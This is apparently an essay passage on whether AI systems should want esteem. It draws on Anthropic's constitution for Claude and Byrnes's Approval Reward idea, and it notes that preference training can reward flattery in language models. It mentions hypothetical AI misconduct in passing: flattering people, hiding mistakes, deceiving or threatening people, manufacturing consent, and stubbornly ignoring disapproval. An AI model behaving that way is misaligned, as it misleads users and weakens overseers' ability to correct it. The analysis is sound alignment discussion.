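Designers might avoid these problems by building an AI that doesn't want esteem at all. Such an AI would have less reason to flatter anyone or to hide a mistake that made it look foolish, though it might still deceive or threaten people to get something else.

Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution for Claude. It doesn't want Claude's psychological security to depend on approval, performance or avoiding mistakes, and hopes this security can come from Claude's own values and intentions. It wants Claude to be helpful out of something like self-assured generosity rather than "anxious servility". It also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI, so Claude is supposed to accept correction without needing praise.

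People can seek someone's consent without seeking their admiration. A surgeon may refuse to operate without a patient's consent and not care whether the patient admires her. An AI could likewise treat an objection as a reason to stop, or as evidence that it had made a mistake, without feeling worse about itself. It would then have no motive to manufacture consent to protect its self-esteem, although it might have another motive to do so if it badly wanted to go ahead.

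In a brain-like AGI, the wish for prestige might be harder to separate from respect for what others want, because Byrnes traces both to the same Approval Reward. Leaving out that reward would remove his main safeguard against an AI that pursued people's pleasure regardless of what they said about it. An AI that didn't mind disapproval could also be stubborn. People often reconsider when their friends disapprove, but an AI that was sure of its own values might not.

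Language models pose the opposite problem, because they can acquire a drive for esteem that their developers didn't plan. They learn from the writing of people who want to be admired, and developers often train them further on people's preferences, which tend to reward flattery. Even if a constitution describes an AI that doesn't need approval, developers would still have to test whether the trained model needs it.
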